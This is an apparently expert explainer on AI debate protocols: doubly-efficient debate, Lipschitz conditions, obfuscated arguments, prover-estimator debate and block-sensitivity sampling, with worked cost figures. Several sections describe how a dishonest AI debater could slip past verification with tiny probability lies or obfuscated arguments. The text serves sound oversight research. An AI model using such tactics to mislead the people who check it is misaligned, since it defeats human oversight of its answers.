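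Finally, the human answer at the disputed step has to match H. If the lawyer misreads clause 6,203 and approves it, Alice wins and the bad contract passes, because the verifier has no second answer to compare it with. Asking about every clause isn't safer under the same rule. If lawyers wrongly reject 1 percent of acceptable clauses, a full check of a sound contract would produce about 100 false rejections, and one is enough to fail it. In the debate, a dishonest Bob gets only one attempt at a false rejection, though his chances are better than 1 percent if he can predict which clauses lawyers tend to misread.

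## Counting queries when human answers vary

The protocols for fixed answers rely on a true transcript that every honest debater can reproduce. When people disagree, no such transcript exists. If 70 percent of lawyers would accept an indemnity clause and 30 percent would reject it, two honest runs of the same instructions can record different answers and reach different verdicts, even though neither contains a mistake.

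One query can't settle a dispute about this clause either. If Alice wrote "accepted" and Bob objects, the verifier's one lawyer will side with Bob 30 percent of the time, even though Alice recorded the more common answer. If the rules instead allowed any answer that some lawyer might give, Alice could pick whichever one helped her at each clause. In the version for random answers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have Alice state how likely each answer is, and a coin toss decides which one goes into the transcript.

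### Small errors that add up

Alice can now lie about the probabilities, and tiny lies may be enough to change the result. Suppose M queries one lawyer about each of 1,000 clauses and passes the contract only if every answer is yes. If each clause has a 99.88 percent chance of approval, the contract passes with probability 0.9988^1000, or about 30 percent, which is below 1/3, so the correct answer is "no". If Alice states 99.97 percent for every clause, the probability rises to 74 percent, which is above 2/3, and the answer becomes "yes".

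Alice is off by only 0.09 percentage points at each step. If the verifier asked 100 lawyers about one of the clauses, the chance that all 100 would approve it is about 89 percent at the true rate and 97 percent at Alice's rate, so the check would rarely expose her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, in general, errors on the order of 1/T at each of T steps can change the final probability by an amount that doesn't shrink as T grows.

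### The Lipschitz condition

Their solution is to limit the theorem to instructions whose outcome is not too sensitive to such errors. A machine M is K-Lipschitz at H if, for every other oracle H′,

max over x of |P[M^H(x) = 1] − P[M^H′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max over z of |P[H(z) = 1] − P[H′(z) = 1]|.

The left side is the largest change, over all inputs x, in the chance that M outputs 1 ("yes") when one oracle replaces the other. The right side is K times the largest difference between the two oracles' answer probabilities on any question z. So if no answer probability moves by more than e, the chance of a "yes" moves by at most K times e. (The paper prints a strict inequality, which makes no practical difference.) In the example with 1,000 clauses, a shift of 0.0009 moved the final probability by 0.44, so K is at least 488.

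Every machine that runs for T steps satisfies the condition with K on the order of T, so the condition is informative only if K is much smaller than T. In the conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a poll. Small errors in how people answer barely affect the average, but changing even one answer flips the XOR of the answers, which is 1 if an odd number of people say yes. They argue that there is little point in carrying out such a fragile computation accurately, even with real human answers at every step.

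This is convincing for XOR, which few people would want to know, but less so for the contract check. That check is about as fragile, but clients would naturally request it because one bad clause can be very costly.

### How the protocol runs

Alice claims that M outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes it. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and a larger d means that the stated probabilities must be more accurate. The debate goes through the T steps of M in order:

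1. Alice states the probability p that the current step writes a 1, given the earlier entries that it reads.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. Alice writes 1 in the transcript if the result is at most p, and otherwise writes 0.
4. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it.
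5. If Bob stops it at a query, the verifier puts that question to H 192d² ln 100 times and calculates the share of yes answers. Alice loses if this share differs from p by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise she wins. If the step is mechanical, the verifier carries it out without asking anyone.
6. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript is the verdict.

Suppose Alice states 0.7 for the indemnity clause, and the two copies return 0.62 and 0.81. The sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. Since this is below 0.7, the transcript records an acceptance. If at least one of the two numbers is truly random, every result between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so neither side can control the result alone. The copies have to be separate because a debater who saw the other number first could choose its own to get any result it wanted.

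A dishonest Bob could wait for an unlucky coin toss and then stop the debate. This rarely helps him, because the verifier checks the probability Alice stated, not the result of the toss. If her probability is accurate enough, she wins the check at least 98 percent of the time.

The protocol uses different margins for the different participants so that sampling errors don't hurt the honest side:

| Margin | General value | Value for K = 1 |
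|---|---|---|
| Error allowed in an honest debater's estimate | 1/(8d) | 1/1200, or 0.08 percentage points |
| Difference at which the verifier rules against Alice | 1/(4d) | 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points |
| Difference at which an honest Bob stops the debate | 1/(2d) | 1/300, or 0.33 percentage points |

If an honest Alice's number and the verifier's sample are each off by less than 1/(8d), they differ by less than 1/(4d), so she wins. An honest Bob stops the debate only if Alice's number is at least 1/(2d) from his estimate. Even if his estimate and the verifier's sample are each off by almost 1/(8d) in her favor, her number is still more than 1/(4d) from the verifier's sample, so he wins. In the caffeine task, where Alice stated 3/4, "close enough" would mean between 74.83 and 75.17 percent for K = 1.

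### The theorem and the nearby oracle

Theorem 6.2 gives a debate protocol for any problem that a K-Lipschitz machine decides in T steps. The protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60 percent of the time. The verifier makes O(K²) queries and runs in O(K² + l log T) time. The honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time.

The proof treats Alice's errors as a change of oracle. If Bob never stops the debate, the transcript is a run of M with a slightly different oracle H′, whose answer probabilities are the ones Alice stated. The proof builds H′ by working backward from the last step and changing one probability at a time. An honest Bob almost always stops the debate when Alice is off by 3/(4d) or more, so H′ stays within 1/d of H on every question. By the Lipschitz condition, the chance of a "yes" verdict changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

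Sampling errors account for the rest of the gap. An honest Alice starts with a probability of at least 2/3 and loses up to 1/150 because of the nearby oracle. One factor of 49/50 allows for the chance that one of her own estimates is too inaccurate, and a second allows for a misleading sample when the verifier checks her. The result is (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.634. For a dishonest Alice, the bound is 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, which equals 2/5. The 1/25 covers large lies that get past Bob or the verifier, and the 1/50 covers the chance that Bob stops the debate by mistake.

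Holland and colleagues restate the theorem with completeness 2/3, but this proof supports only about 0.634, so 3/5 is the safer figure. They also show that the margins let Alice shift her probabilities slightly without affecting who wins, and that the information she conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that M never asks exactly the same question twice. Suppose M asks one question millions of times and outputs 1 if the first half of the answers contains clearly more yeses than the second half. Raising or lowering the probability of a yes for the whole run affects both halves equally, so K is small. But Alice can state a slightly higher probability in the first half and a slightly lower one in the second. Each stated probability passes the verifier's check, yet with enough repetitions M's output changes. The fix is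 to add the step number to each question and let each question's probability vary separately when calculating K.

### When Alice proposes the solution

Theorem 7.2 extends the result to tasks where Alice must also supply a solution, called a witness, such as a draft contract with an argument for it. These tasks belong to MA^H, a version of NP^H in which the check can involve chance. Some witness passes with probability above 2/3 if the correct answer is "yes", and every witness passes with probability below 1/3 if it is "no".

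The two sides debate the computation of the machine that checks Alice's witness, as in the version for fixed answers. The three resource bounds, the completeness and the soundness are the same as in Theorem 6.2.

The witness is part of the machine's input, so K has to hold for every draft that Alice might submit. She could write one with hundreds of barely acceptable clauses, so that small errors in the probabilities determine the verdict. A value of K calculated from ordinary drafts wouldn't cover such a draft.

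### What "constant" means in human answers

If K doesn't depend on T, neither does the number of human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the most interesting case and describe the cost as constant. They don't calculate the constant, but it follows from the numbers in their protocol. For K = 1, d is 150, and the verifier needs

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million human answers.

At the lawyers' rate, checking one disputed step would cost about $318 million and take 1.7 million hours. With fixed answers, the same check costs $16. The number of answers required also grows with the square of K, so K = 10 would require about 2 billion.

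Part of this comes from a loose estimate in the proof. The paper bounds the chance that the average of N answers is off by s or more by 2e^(−s²N/3). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sample averages, gives the tighter bound 2e^(−2s²N), which reduces the required sample by a factor of six. The debate would still need 32 × 150² × ln 100, or about 3.3 million answers, which would cost $53 million.

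A better inequality can't reduce the number much further, because the sample has to be accurate to within 1/1200. When people are evenly split, reaching this accuracy 98 percent of the time takes about 1.9 million answers under the usual normal approximation. Questions on which nearly everyone agrees need far fewer answers. Around 10,000 are enough to distinguish a "no" rate below 1/1200 from one above 1/400.

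These figures apply only when Bob stops the debate at a query; otherwise it needs no human answers. If he does so in one debate out of 1,000, the published constants give an average of about 19,900 answers per debate. But repeating the debate 101 times to make the verdict more reliable could require 2 billion answers.

An honest Alice also has to predict, to within 1/(1200K) at every step, the share of people who would say yes. For K = 1, if 70 percent of lawyers would accept a clause, her number has to be between 69.92 and 70.08 percent. In the proof, she does this by sampling her own model of H. With a million steps and K = 1, that takes about 80 million simulated answers for each query. A debater that can state the probability directly doesn't need to sample, but its number has to be just as accurate.

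### The computer-checked version

The conference paper prints the same constants as the 2023 version, so the figures above apply to both. Both versions say that the computer-checked proof uses different constants, which readers should trust when in doubt. The 19.9 million figure therefore applies to the printed protocol, not the formalized one. Any formalized version that draws independent samples and needs the same accuracy would still require millions of answers.

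The formalization is written in Lean 4, a programming language that checks every step of a mathematical proof. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it focuses on correctness and counts only oracle queries as time. Its Lipschitz condition applies to one input at a time, whereas the paper takes the worst case over all inputs. This slightly strengthens the theorem, because a contract that is easy to judge no longer needs a large K just because other contracts are borderline.

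Irving (2023) posted the code for the protocol in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. The code replaces the exchange of random numbers with an outside source of randomness. Bob has to accept or reject Alice's probability before the coin toss, so he cannot wait for an unlucky result. Every player also receives the whole transcript so far, which grows by one entry per step, so no two steps present the same question.

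An early description of the formalized theorem gave both completeness and soundness as 3/5. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked about the numbers, Irving explained that both are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. A soundness of 3/5 therefore means that an honest Bob wins at least 60 percent of the time. This is the same guarantee as the paper's soundness of 2/5, which is the maximum probability that an honest Bob loses and so has to be below 1/2.

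### K for four tasks

The size of K depends on how the instructions combine the human answers. Each of the following tasks involves m items with a separate question about each one:

- **One random item.** M picks an item at random, asks about it and outputs the answer. The chance of a "yes" is the average of the m probabilities, so a shift of e in all of them moves it by e, and K is 1.
- **A lopsided majority.** M asks about every item and outputs the majority answer, and each answer is yes with probability 2/3. Small shifts hardly matter when m is large. Reversing the verdict requires pushing the probabilities from 2/3 to just below 1/2, a shift of slightly more than 1/6. That moves the chance of a "yes" from almost 1 to almost 0, so K is about 6.
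- **A near-tied majority.** The instructions are the same, but each answer is yes with probability close to 1/2. Raising every probability by e adds about em to the expected number of yeses, while chance alone moves the count by about half the square root of m. K is therefore proportional to the square root of m, and a more exact calculation gives √(2m/π), or about 0.8√m.
- **A chain.** M outputs 1 only if all m answers are yes. If every answer is almost certain to be yes, lowering each probability by a small e reduces the chance of passing by about me, so K can be as large as m.

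Li and colleagues similarly compare a two-thirds majority with a majority of 50 out of 99, using a measure called fractional block sensitivity.

For 10,000 items, the published constants give the following costs:

| Task | K | Human answers without debate | Human answers if Bob stops the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random item | 1 | 1 | 19.9 million |
| Lopsided majority | About 6 | 10,000 | About 720 million |
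| Near-tied majority | About 80 | 10,000 | About 127 billion |
| Chain | Up to 10,000 | 10,000 | Up to 2 quadrillion |

In all four cases, debate needs far more human answers than asking people directly. A larger m doesn't help for the near-tied majority. K² is about 0.64m, so the number of human answers in the debate grows as fast as the number needed when asking directly. For the chain, the number in the debate grows even faster.

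The lopsided majority has a constant K, so with enough items the debate would need fewer answers than asking about every item would. But a user could instead ask about 101 randomly chosen items and take the majority, which gives the right verdict more than 99.9 percent of the time. No small group of items has much influence on the result, which is why K is low and also why random sampling works.

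### When debate saves human time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that Theorem 6.2 gives a meaningful saving when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. K² then grows more slowly than T, so for long enough computations the debate needs fewer queries than the computation has steps. But T also includes mechanical steps, which made up most of the 24 million steps in the earlier contract example. The saving in human time depends on how K² compares with the number of human answers. The Lean version makes this comparison by counting only queries.

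The best candidates are tasks that need a very large number of human answers, can't be settled by sampling, and have a low K. A more robust version of the contract check has all three properties. For each clause, M asks 101 lawyers and takes the majority answer, and it passes the contract only if every clause passes. If the contract has 10,000 clauses and at least 90 percent of lawyers agree about each one, K falls from as much as 10,000 to about 4, because small shifts in how lawyers answer no longer change any clause's majority. Sampling a few clauses still wouldn't work, since one bad clause is enough to fail the contract.

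Even so, the debate could require about 320 million human answers, compared with 1.01 million for the full check. With the published constants, debate needs fewer human answers than the full check only for contracts with more than roughly 6 million clauses.

If every question has a clear majority, the user can spend much less by defining H as the majority opinion, which is fixed, and running the cross-examination protocol from the previous section. When Bob names a clause, the verifier asks nine lawyers about it and takes the majority answer. If 90 percent of lawyers agree, this answer is right about 99.9 percent of the time, and the panel costs $144. The full check needs larger panels because the answers on all 10,000 clauses must be right, instead of just one.

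This approach is weakest when lawyers are almost evenly split on a clause. If 52 percent would accept it, the vote of a nine-lawyer panel matches the majority view among lawyers only about 55 percent of the time, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to that clause.

Naming the rater in the query avoids this problem. M can pick a lawyer at random and make the query: "Would lawyer 37 accept this clause?" If each lawyer always gives the same answer, the only randomness is in the choice of lawyer, which Alice and Bob can settle with their joint coin toss. The verifier then needs just one answer, from lawyer 37, whatever the value of K. But the debaters have to predict what each lawyer would say, which may be much harder than predicting the majority.

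## When the full human-checkable argument is too long to write out

The protocols so far reduce the number of human answers needed, but Alice still has to write out every step that a person could check. If that record is too long for her to produce, the one-step check cannot start.

Arguments this long are likely to be common, because knowing something is often much easier than justifying it to an outsider. An experienced engineer may be right to trust a design at a glance and still need months to write a case that a layperson could check line by line. A language model that has learned good heuristics from its training data is in the same position. The obvious remedy is for Alice to write a short argument in terms that only the AI systems understand, and expand just the parts that Bob disputes.

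### A second oracle for what the AI systems know

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving model this remedy by adding a second oracle, which represents what the AI systems know. Both oracles can now answer yes, no or "I don't know". The AI oracle gives the same answer as H whenever H answers yes or no, and it can also answer some questions on which H returns "I don't know".

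If the AI oracle's extra answers had no connection to human judgment, people would have no way to check them. The model therefore assumes that a program with access only to H can reproduce any answer the AI oracle gives, so each answer stands in for a human-checkable computation that nobody has written out. The program may need many steps, and a function of the question's length gives the number.

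Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, each step is a question to the AI oracle, and justifying each answer takes 1,000 human-checkable steps. A full transcript would have a million steps, but under the recursive protocol Alice writes only 2,000. She first writes the 1,000-step plan, and Bob picks one step. She then writes the 1,000-step justification for that step alone, and Bob picks a step within it. The verifier checks this last step with at most one query to H.

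Adding more levels shortens the written argument further. The AI oracle's answers can depend on those of a slightly weaker oracle, whose answers depend on a weaker one still, and so on down to H. With D levels of m steps each, Alice writes about D × m steps instead of m^D. For three levels of 1,000 steps, she writes about 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

All of this depends on Bob naming a false step at every level. When H could answer every question, Bob found the false step by predicting H's answers. Now the plan can include questions on which even the AI oracle returns "I don't know", and Alice can still write "yes" next to them.

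### How an obfuscated argument defeats the splitting

Let x be the product of two large secret primes, as in RSA encryption. Fast tests can show that x is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten intervals and writes "no factor here" beside each.

Nine of the ten statements are true. Bob has run the fast test, so he is certain that one is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which. If he guesses, he has a 90 percent chance of picking a true statement, and everything Alice says from then on can also be true. A 2,048-bit number has about 10^308 candidate factors below its square root, so Bob has almost no chance of guessing his way down to the right one.

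This is an obfuscated argument. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, and producing the argument took her almost no effort. The earlier protocols avoid this problem because Bob can check each of their steps himself.

Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people. They didn't think the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest side can offer a proof that the primality test works, and a judge could learn that this proof looks nothing like a list of unchecked intervals. They were more worried about physics questions. For every one they had been studying, they believed they could build a dishonest argument that nobody could tell apart from an honest one.

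In their strategy, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. After ten such sub-claims, a debater with a wrong answer has on average about five false premises to build on, but doesn't know which ones are false.

Honest arguments on the same questions were also long, and an error in any of many places could make them fail. Barnes and Christiano show two that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at the end of a branch was between "about 100 percent" and "96 percent". To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

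They concluded that an argument deserves trust only if checking random parts of it would expose a flaw. This holds if the argument is short, or if its conclusion can be false only when many of its parts are false. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Problems with planted answers

Brown-Cohen and Irving's first idea for a defense was to let Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the factoring case, Bob multiplies two primes of his own and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy answers incorrectly, Bob can move the debate to his own number, where he wins because he knows the factors. If it answers correctly, he has to dispute a step in Alice's original argument.

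This works only if Bob can create problems together with their solutions and Alice can't distinguish them from the problems that come up in real debates. Neither condition is guaranteed. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input with a given output is infeasible. If Alice's sub-claims are about whether such inputs exist, Bob can't construct an example any more easily than she can find one. The copy could also answer "I don't know", which would discredit Alice's argument only if Bob could show that his problem was no harder than hers.

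### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has Bob estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of requiring him to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong, which she can't do if neither of them can locate the flaw.

The combining rule says how the answers to the sub-claims determine the answer to the claim above them, and everyone knows it in advance. Each split produces w sub-claims, and there are D levels of splitting. The game goes as follows:

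1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is "yes". A coin with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small initial reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice declares whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into w sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to all the sub-claims together, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from these probabilities produces a set of answers, and the combining rule turns them into a yes or a no for the current claim.
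4. Alice earns points if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she declared, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the game continues with it.
6. At the last level, the verifier puts the remaining question to H, and the points depend on the gap between the human answer and Bob's probability. A copy of Alice that has seen nothing of the debate supplies the evidence quoted in the question, so she can't tailor it to the dispute.

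Points count for more at each level down. If the points at the bottom have weight 1, those one level up have weight r, those above them r², and so on, where r is less than 1. Bob therefore gains little by misleading early on if he loses points for it at the end, where H answers.

In the factoring example with three levels of ten intervals, Bob says that x is certainly not prime. He gives each interval at the first level a 10 percent chance of containing the factor, each at the second level 1 percent and each at the third 0.1 percent. These numbers are consistent, so Alice can't expect to earn anything as she moves down the levels. At the third level, she says that the 99.9 percent chance Bob gives of an interval not containing the factor is too low. She is right 999 times out of 1,000 and gains 0.001 each time, but she loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero.

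### Stability and the correction of July 2026

Bob can try the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose her argument is a correct proof in which every part has to hold, again with three levels of ten parts. Bob claims that the conclusion is false and spreads the blame evenly, so at the bottom level he is only 0.001 away from the truth. Alice then earns 0.001 at the end. If r is 1/4, she would have earned an initial reward of (1/4)^4, or about 0.004, had Bob been honest, so Bob gains by lying.

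To rule this out, the theorem requires a stable argument. A combining rule is ρ-stable at the correct answers if errors of at most e in Bob's probability for each sub-claim always lead to an error of at most ρ × e in his implied probability for the conclusion. This resembles the Lipschitz condition for varying human answers, except that Bob's errors can be correlated. The proof with ten parts has ρ = 10, since ten errors of 1 percent can add up to 10 percent.

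The original version of the paper defined stability by limiting Bob's error on each sub-claim given the answers already drawn for the others. This definition led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper as authors, found the error and fixed it in the version of July 23, 2026. Stability now limits Bob's overall error on each sub-claim, whatever happens with the others.

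Correlation between failures can make a large difference. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to fail for the claim to lose its majority. If each fails independently with a probability of at most 1 percent, the chance of 17 failures is below one in a quintillion, and the argument looks almost perfectly stable. But if Bob says that papers fail in groups of 17, he can give the conclusion a 3.9 percent chance of being false while keeping each paper's chance of failing at 1 percent.

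### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

Completeness requires that the argument be stable and that an honest Alice be able to answer every sub-claim in it. Under these conditions, with the game's r set to 1/ρ, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(D+1), however much computing power Bob has.

The proof tracks Bob's errors from the main claim down through the levels of sub-claims, numbered from D at the top to 1 at the bottom. Let e_(D+1) be his error on the main claim and e_k his largest error on the sub-claims at level k. Alice always continues with the sub-claim where his error is largest.

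- By lying about the main claim, Bob reduces Alice's initial reward by at most r^(D+1) × e_(D+1).
- At level k, he gains at most r^k × (ρ × e_k − e_(k+1)), because stability limits how far errors of size e_k can move the conclusion.
- At the end, H exposes his last error and he loses e_1.

Since r × ρ = 1, almost all the terms cancel, leaving (r^(D+1) − r^D) × e_(D+1). This is negative if ρ is above 1 and Bob lied at all about the main claim, so his best strategy against an honest Alice is to be honest.

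Soundness doesn't require stability. For every strategy a dishonest Alice might use, Bob has one that keeps her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(D+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. A user who isn't sure whether an argument is stable therefore risks rejecting a good answer, but still has the guarantee against bad ones.

The weak point is how much computation Bob needs. The proof gives him a circuit of size O(w × 2^(3w) × n × D²/η²), where w is the number of sub-claims per split, and the circuit can call Alice's strategy at each gate. The factor 2^(3w) is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for 99. This is an upper bound, so a smaller circuit may exist, but the theorem is useful only when each split has few sub-claims. The margin η also has to be well below 1/ρ^(D+1), or Alice's payoff wouldn't be enough to tell whether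 she was honest.

The proof also shows only that such a Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can distinguish them from the truth, and each correction uses the true answers. Training has to find Bob some other way, because a debate would be unnecessary if the true answers were available.

The result for training covers any Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. If Alice's arguments are stable and she can answer the sub-claims on all but a tiny fraction of questions, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a tolerance that the designer picks. With ε at 1 percent, she answers more than 95 percent correctly. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the one attempt to train this game directly. They did not get truthful play from models with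 one billion parameters each, which is weak evidence about much larger systems.

Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, which prover-estimator debate doesn't provide. A correct proof with a thousand essential steps and a list of a thousand unchecked intervals are both unstable, so neither can be relied on to win. An honest Alice has to find a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

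*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes one way to make arguments robust, which is to support every human judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority. A careful meta-analysis avoids depending on any single study in the same way. But queries to H can't establish that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that share a flawed dataset look like ten independent pieces of evidence, so someone has to know how the studies were produced.

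### Measuring how easily errors can hide

The stability condition turned out to match fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used. Li and colleagues built a simpler protocol around it, in which Bob doesn't estimate probabilities.

Let f be the combining rule and z Alice's list of w answers. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all the answers changes the conclusion f(z). When every part of a proof has to hold, each part is a sensitive block by itself. If 66 of 99 papers are supporting, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block.

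An argument is fragile if it has many separate sensitive blocks, because a fatal error could then be in any of them. Counting blocks that don't overlap gives ordinary block sensitivity. The fractional version lets blocks overlap and gives each block B a weight v_B. It is the solution to a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and all the limits are sums:

fbs_z(f) = max Σ v_B over all sensitive blocks B, with every v_B ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i adding up to at most 1.

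Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on the sub-claims instead of the blocks:

fbs_z(f) = min Σ t_i over all sub-claims i, with every t_i ≥ 0 and the weights t_i inside each sensitive block adding up to at least 1.

The dual describes how to search for an error. It minimizes the total weight on the sub-claims while requiring every set of errors large enough to matter to have a total weight of at least 1.

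When 66 of 99 papers support the claim, the best choice is t_i = 1/17 for each supporting paper and 0 for the others. Any 17 supporting papers have a total weight of exactly 1, and the sum over all 66 is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. If only 50 papers support the claim, losing one changes the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the fractional block sensitivity is 50.

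The weights relate directly to stability if v_B is the probability that Bob assigns to exactly the answers in B being wrong, divided by e. The limit on each sub-claim's weights then means that his error on that sub-claim is at most e, and the sum of the weights, multiplied by e, is the resulting error in the conclusion. The largest value of that sum is ρ in both cases.

### How Bob picks a sub-claim

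The protocol has a sensitivity limit ρ that the designer sets in advance. Alice answers the main question, and at each of the D levels the following happens:

1. Alice splits the current claim into w sub-claims and answers each one. Her answers have to imply what she said about the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the fractional block sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses for making a fragile argument.
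3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i, and the debate continues with it.

After the last level, the verifier puts the remaining question to H. Alice wins if her answer matches.

The verifier must be able to confirm an objection in step 2, since otherwise Bob could defeat every honest argument by calling it fragile. Bob can prove that an argument is fragile by listing sensitive blocks whose weights add up to more than ρ. He never needs to list more than w blocks.

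If Alice's answer to the main question is false, Bob catches her with probability at least ρ^(−D) in a single run. The proof goes one level at a time. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim, and let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered incorrectly. Correcting those answers would reverse her conclusion, so B is a sensitive block, and the weights t_i inside it add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, or she would have lost in step 2. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ, and if he does, Alice has to defend a false claim at the next level too.

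The same reasoning applies at each level, so the chance that she has already lost or is still defending a false claim after D levels is at least (1/ρ)^D. If she is still defending one, her answer at that point contradicts H.

An honest Alice wins every run if she can answer every sub-claim and her argument stays within the limit. Bob only has to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. He doesn't have to know which of them are false or predict what H would say. In principle the verifier could do Bob's task itself. Solving the dual program is easy for a majority vote, where all the supporting papers are interchangeable, but an arbitrary rule on 99 answers could have an astronomical number of sensitive blocks.

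### Two thirds of the papers against a bare majority

Suppose Alice's argument has three levels, and at each level a claim is true if most of its 99 sub-claims are true. The full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final questions, or leaves. The table compares an argument that has 66 yes answers at every split with one that has 50.

| | 66 of 99 | 50 of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers needed to change one conclusion | 17 | 1 |
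| Sensitivity limit ρ | 4 | 50 |
| Smallest chance that Bob picks a wrong answer at one level | 26% | 2% |
| ρ³ | 64 | 125,000 |
| Runs needed to catch a false claim with 99% probability | 293 | About 576,000 |
| Human answers, one per run | 293 | About 576,000 |
| Cost at $16 per answer | About $4,700 | About $9.2 million |

Asking H about all 970,299 leaves would cost about $15.5 million. The robust argument therefore saves more than 99.9 percent of the human effort, while the fragile one saves less than half.

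A single run is a poor test because, even with the robust argument, a dishonest Alice may win up to 63 out of 64 runs. Soundness requires her chance of winning every run to be below one half, which takes 45 runs. One run can still be useful in training, because an honest Alice never loses and a dishonest one sometimes does.

The number of human answers needed also grows with the depth of the argument. At six levels, a 99 percent chance of catching a false claim takes about 18,900 runs and the same number of human answers. The cross-examination protocol would need only one human answer, but Alice would have to write out more than 900 billion leaves. In the sampling protocol, she answers 594 sub-claims per run, or about 11 million in total.

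The sensitivity limit also rejects some true claims. With ρ set to 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers. If there are exactly 65, the value is 65/16, slightly above 4, so an honest Alice loses even though the majority isn't close. Raising the limit to 5 would admit this argument but would nearly double the number of runs at three levels.

For some arguments, random sampling is no better than checking everything. The most natural way to split a long transcript is into two halves, both of which must be correct. Each split then has w = 2 and ρ = 2, so ρ^D equals the number of leaves. The factoring argument has the same problem, with ten intervals instead of two halves. Unless the limit is at least 10, Bob wins immediately by pointing out that the argument is fragile.

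### Advantages over prover-estimator debate

The two protocols work for the same class of problems, those with stable arguments. But Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate allows Alice to be wrong on a small share of them. A 5 percent error rate is much more serious if all the errors are about one dangerous kind of contract.

In the sampling protocol, honesty is also a dominant strategy for both sides. Bob follows the same rule whatever Alice does, so the protocol doesn't depend on finding a response tailored to her strategy, as prover-estimator debate does. He also doesn't have to represent the probabilities of 2^w combinations of answers, so wide splits such as the 99 papers become feasible.

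Prover-estimator debate lets Alice choose where to continue, and she may know which sub-claim would expose a misleading Bob. The sampling protocol doesn't need her to choose, because an honest Alice is correct about every sub-claim.

### A lower bound on the total number of queries

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats H as a black box. Their lower bound holds even when an honest Bob, facing a dishonest Alice, merges with the judge into a single checker that sees the entire argument, can talk to Alice without limit and chooses each query in light of earlier answers. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker with an error rate of at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^D queries to H.

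For the three-level argument with 66 of 99, ρ³ is about 58.5, so a checker that is right 99 percent of the time needs at least 58 queries. The sampling protocol uses 293, about five times as many. Both numbers grow as ρ^D with the argument's depth D, so the ratio stays roughly constant.

The checker makes N queries, so its probabilities of querying each leaf add up to at most N. Because the sensitive blocks of the whole argument are spread so widely, at least one block receives on average no more than N/ρ^D queries. The proof replaces H with an oracle that gives the opposite answers on that block and agrees with H everywhere else. This changes the conclusion, but the checker can detect the change only if it queries the block, which is unlikely when N is much smaller than ρ^D.

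The leaves have to be different questions. If all 99 sub-claims rested on the same human judgment, one query would settle them all.

The bound applies to the combined work of Bob and the judge. It adds Bob's queries, which take no human time, to the judge's, so it is not a minimum number of human answers. Li and colleagues note that the earlier doubly efficient protocol needs only one query by the judge for the same argument, although the debaters then have to work through all w^D leaves.

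Within the model, one human answer can be enough without exploring every leaf. Bob can play the 293 runs himself, compare Alice's final answers with his own predictions of H, and bring the verifier only one run in which they disagree. An honest Alice still wins, since her answer matches H in whichever run he brings. A dishonest Alice still loses with 99 percent probability, and the human cost falls from about $4,700 to $16. However, this requires Bob to predict H correctly, which the published protocol does not.

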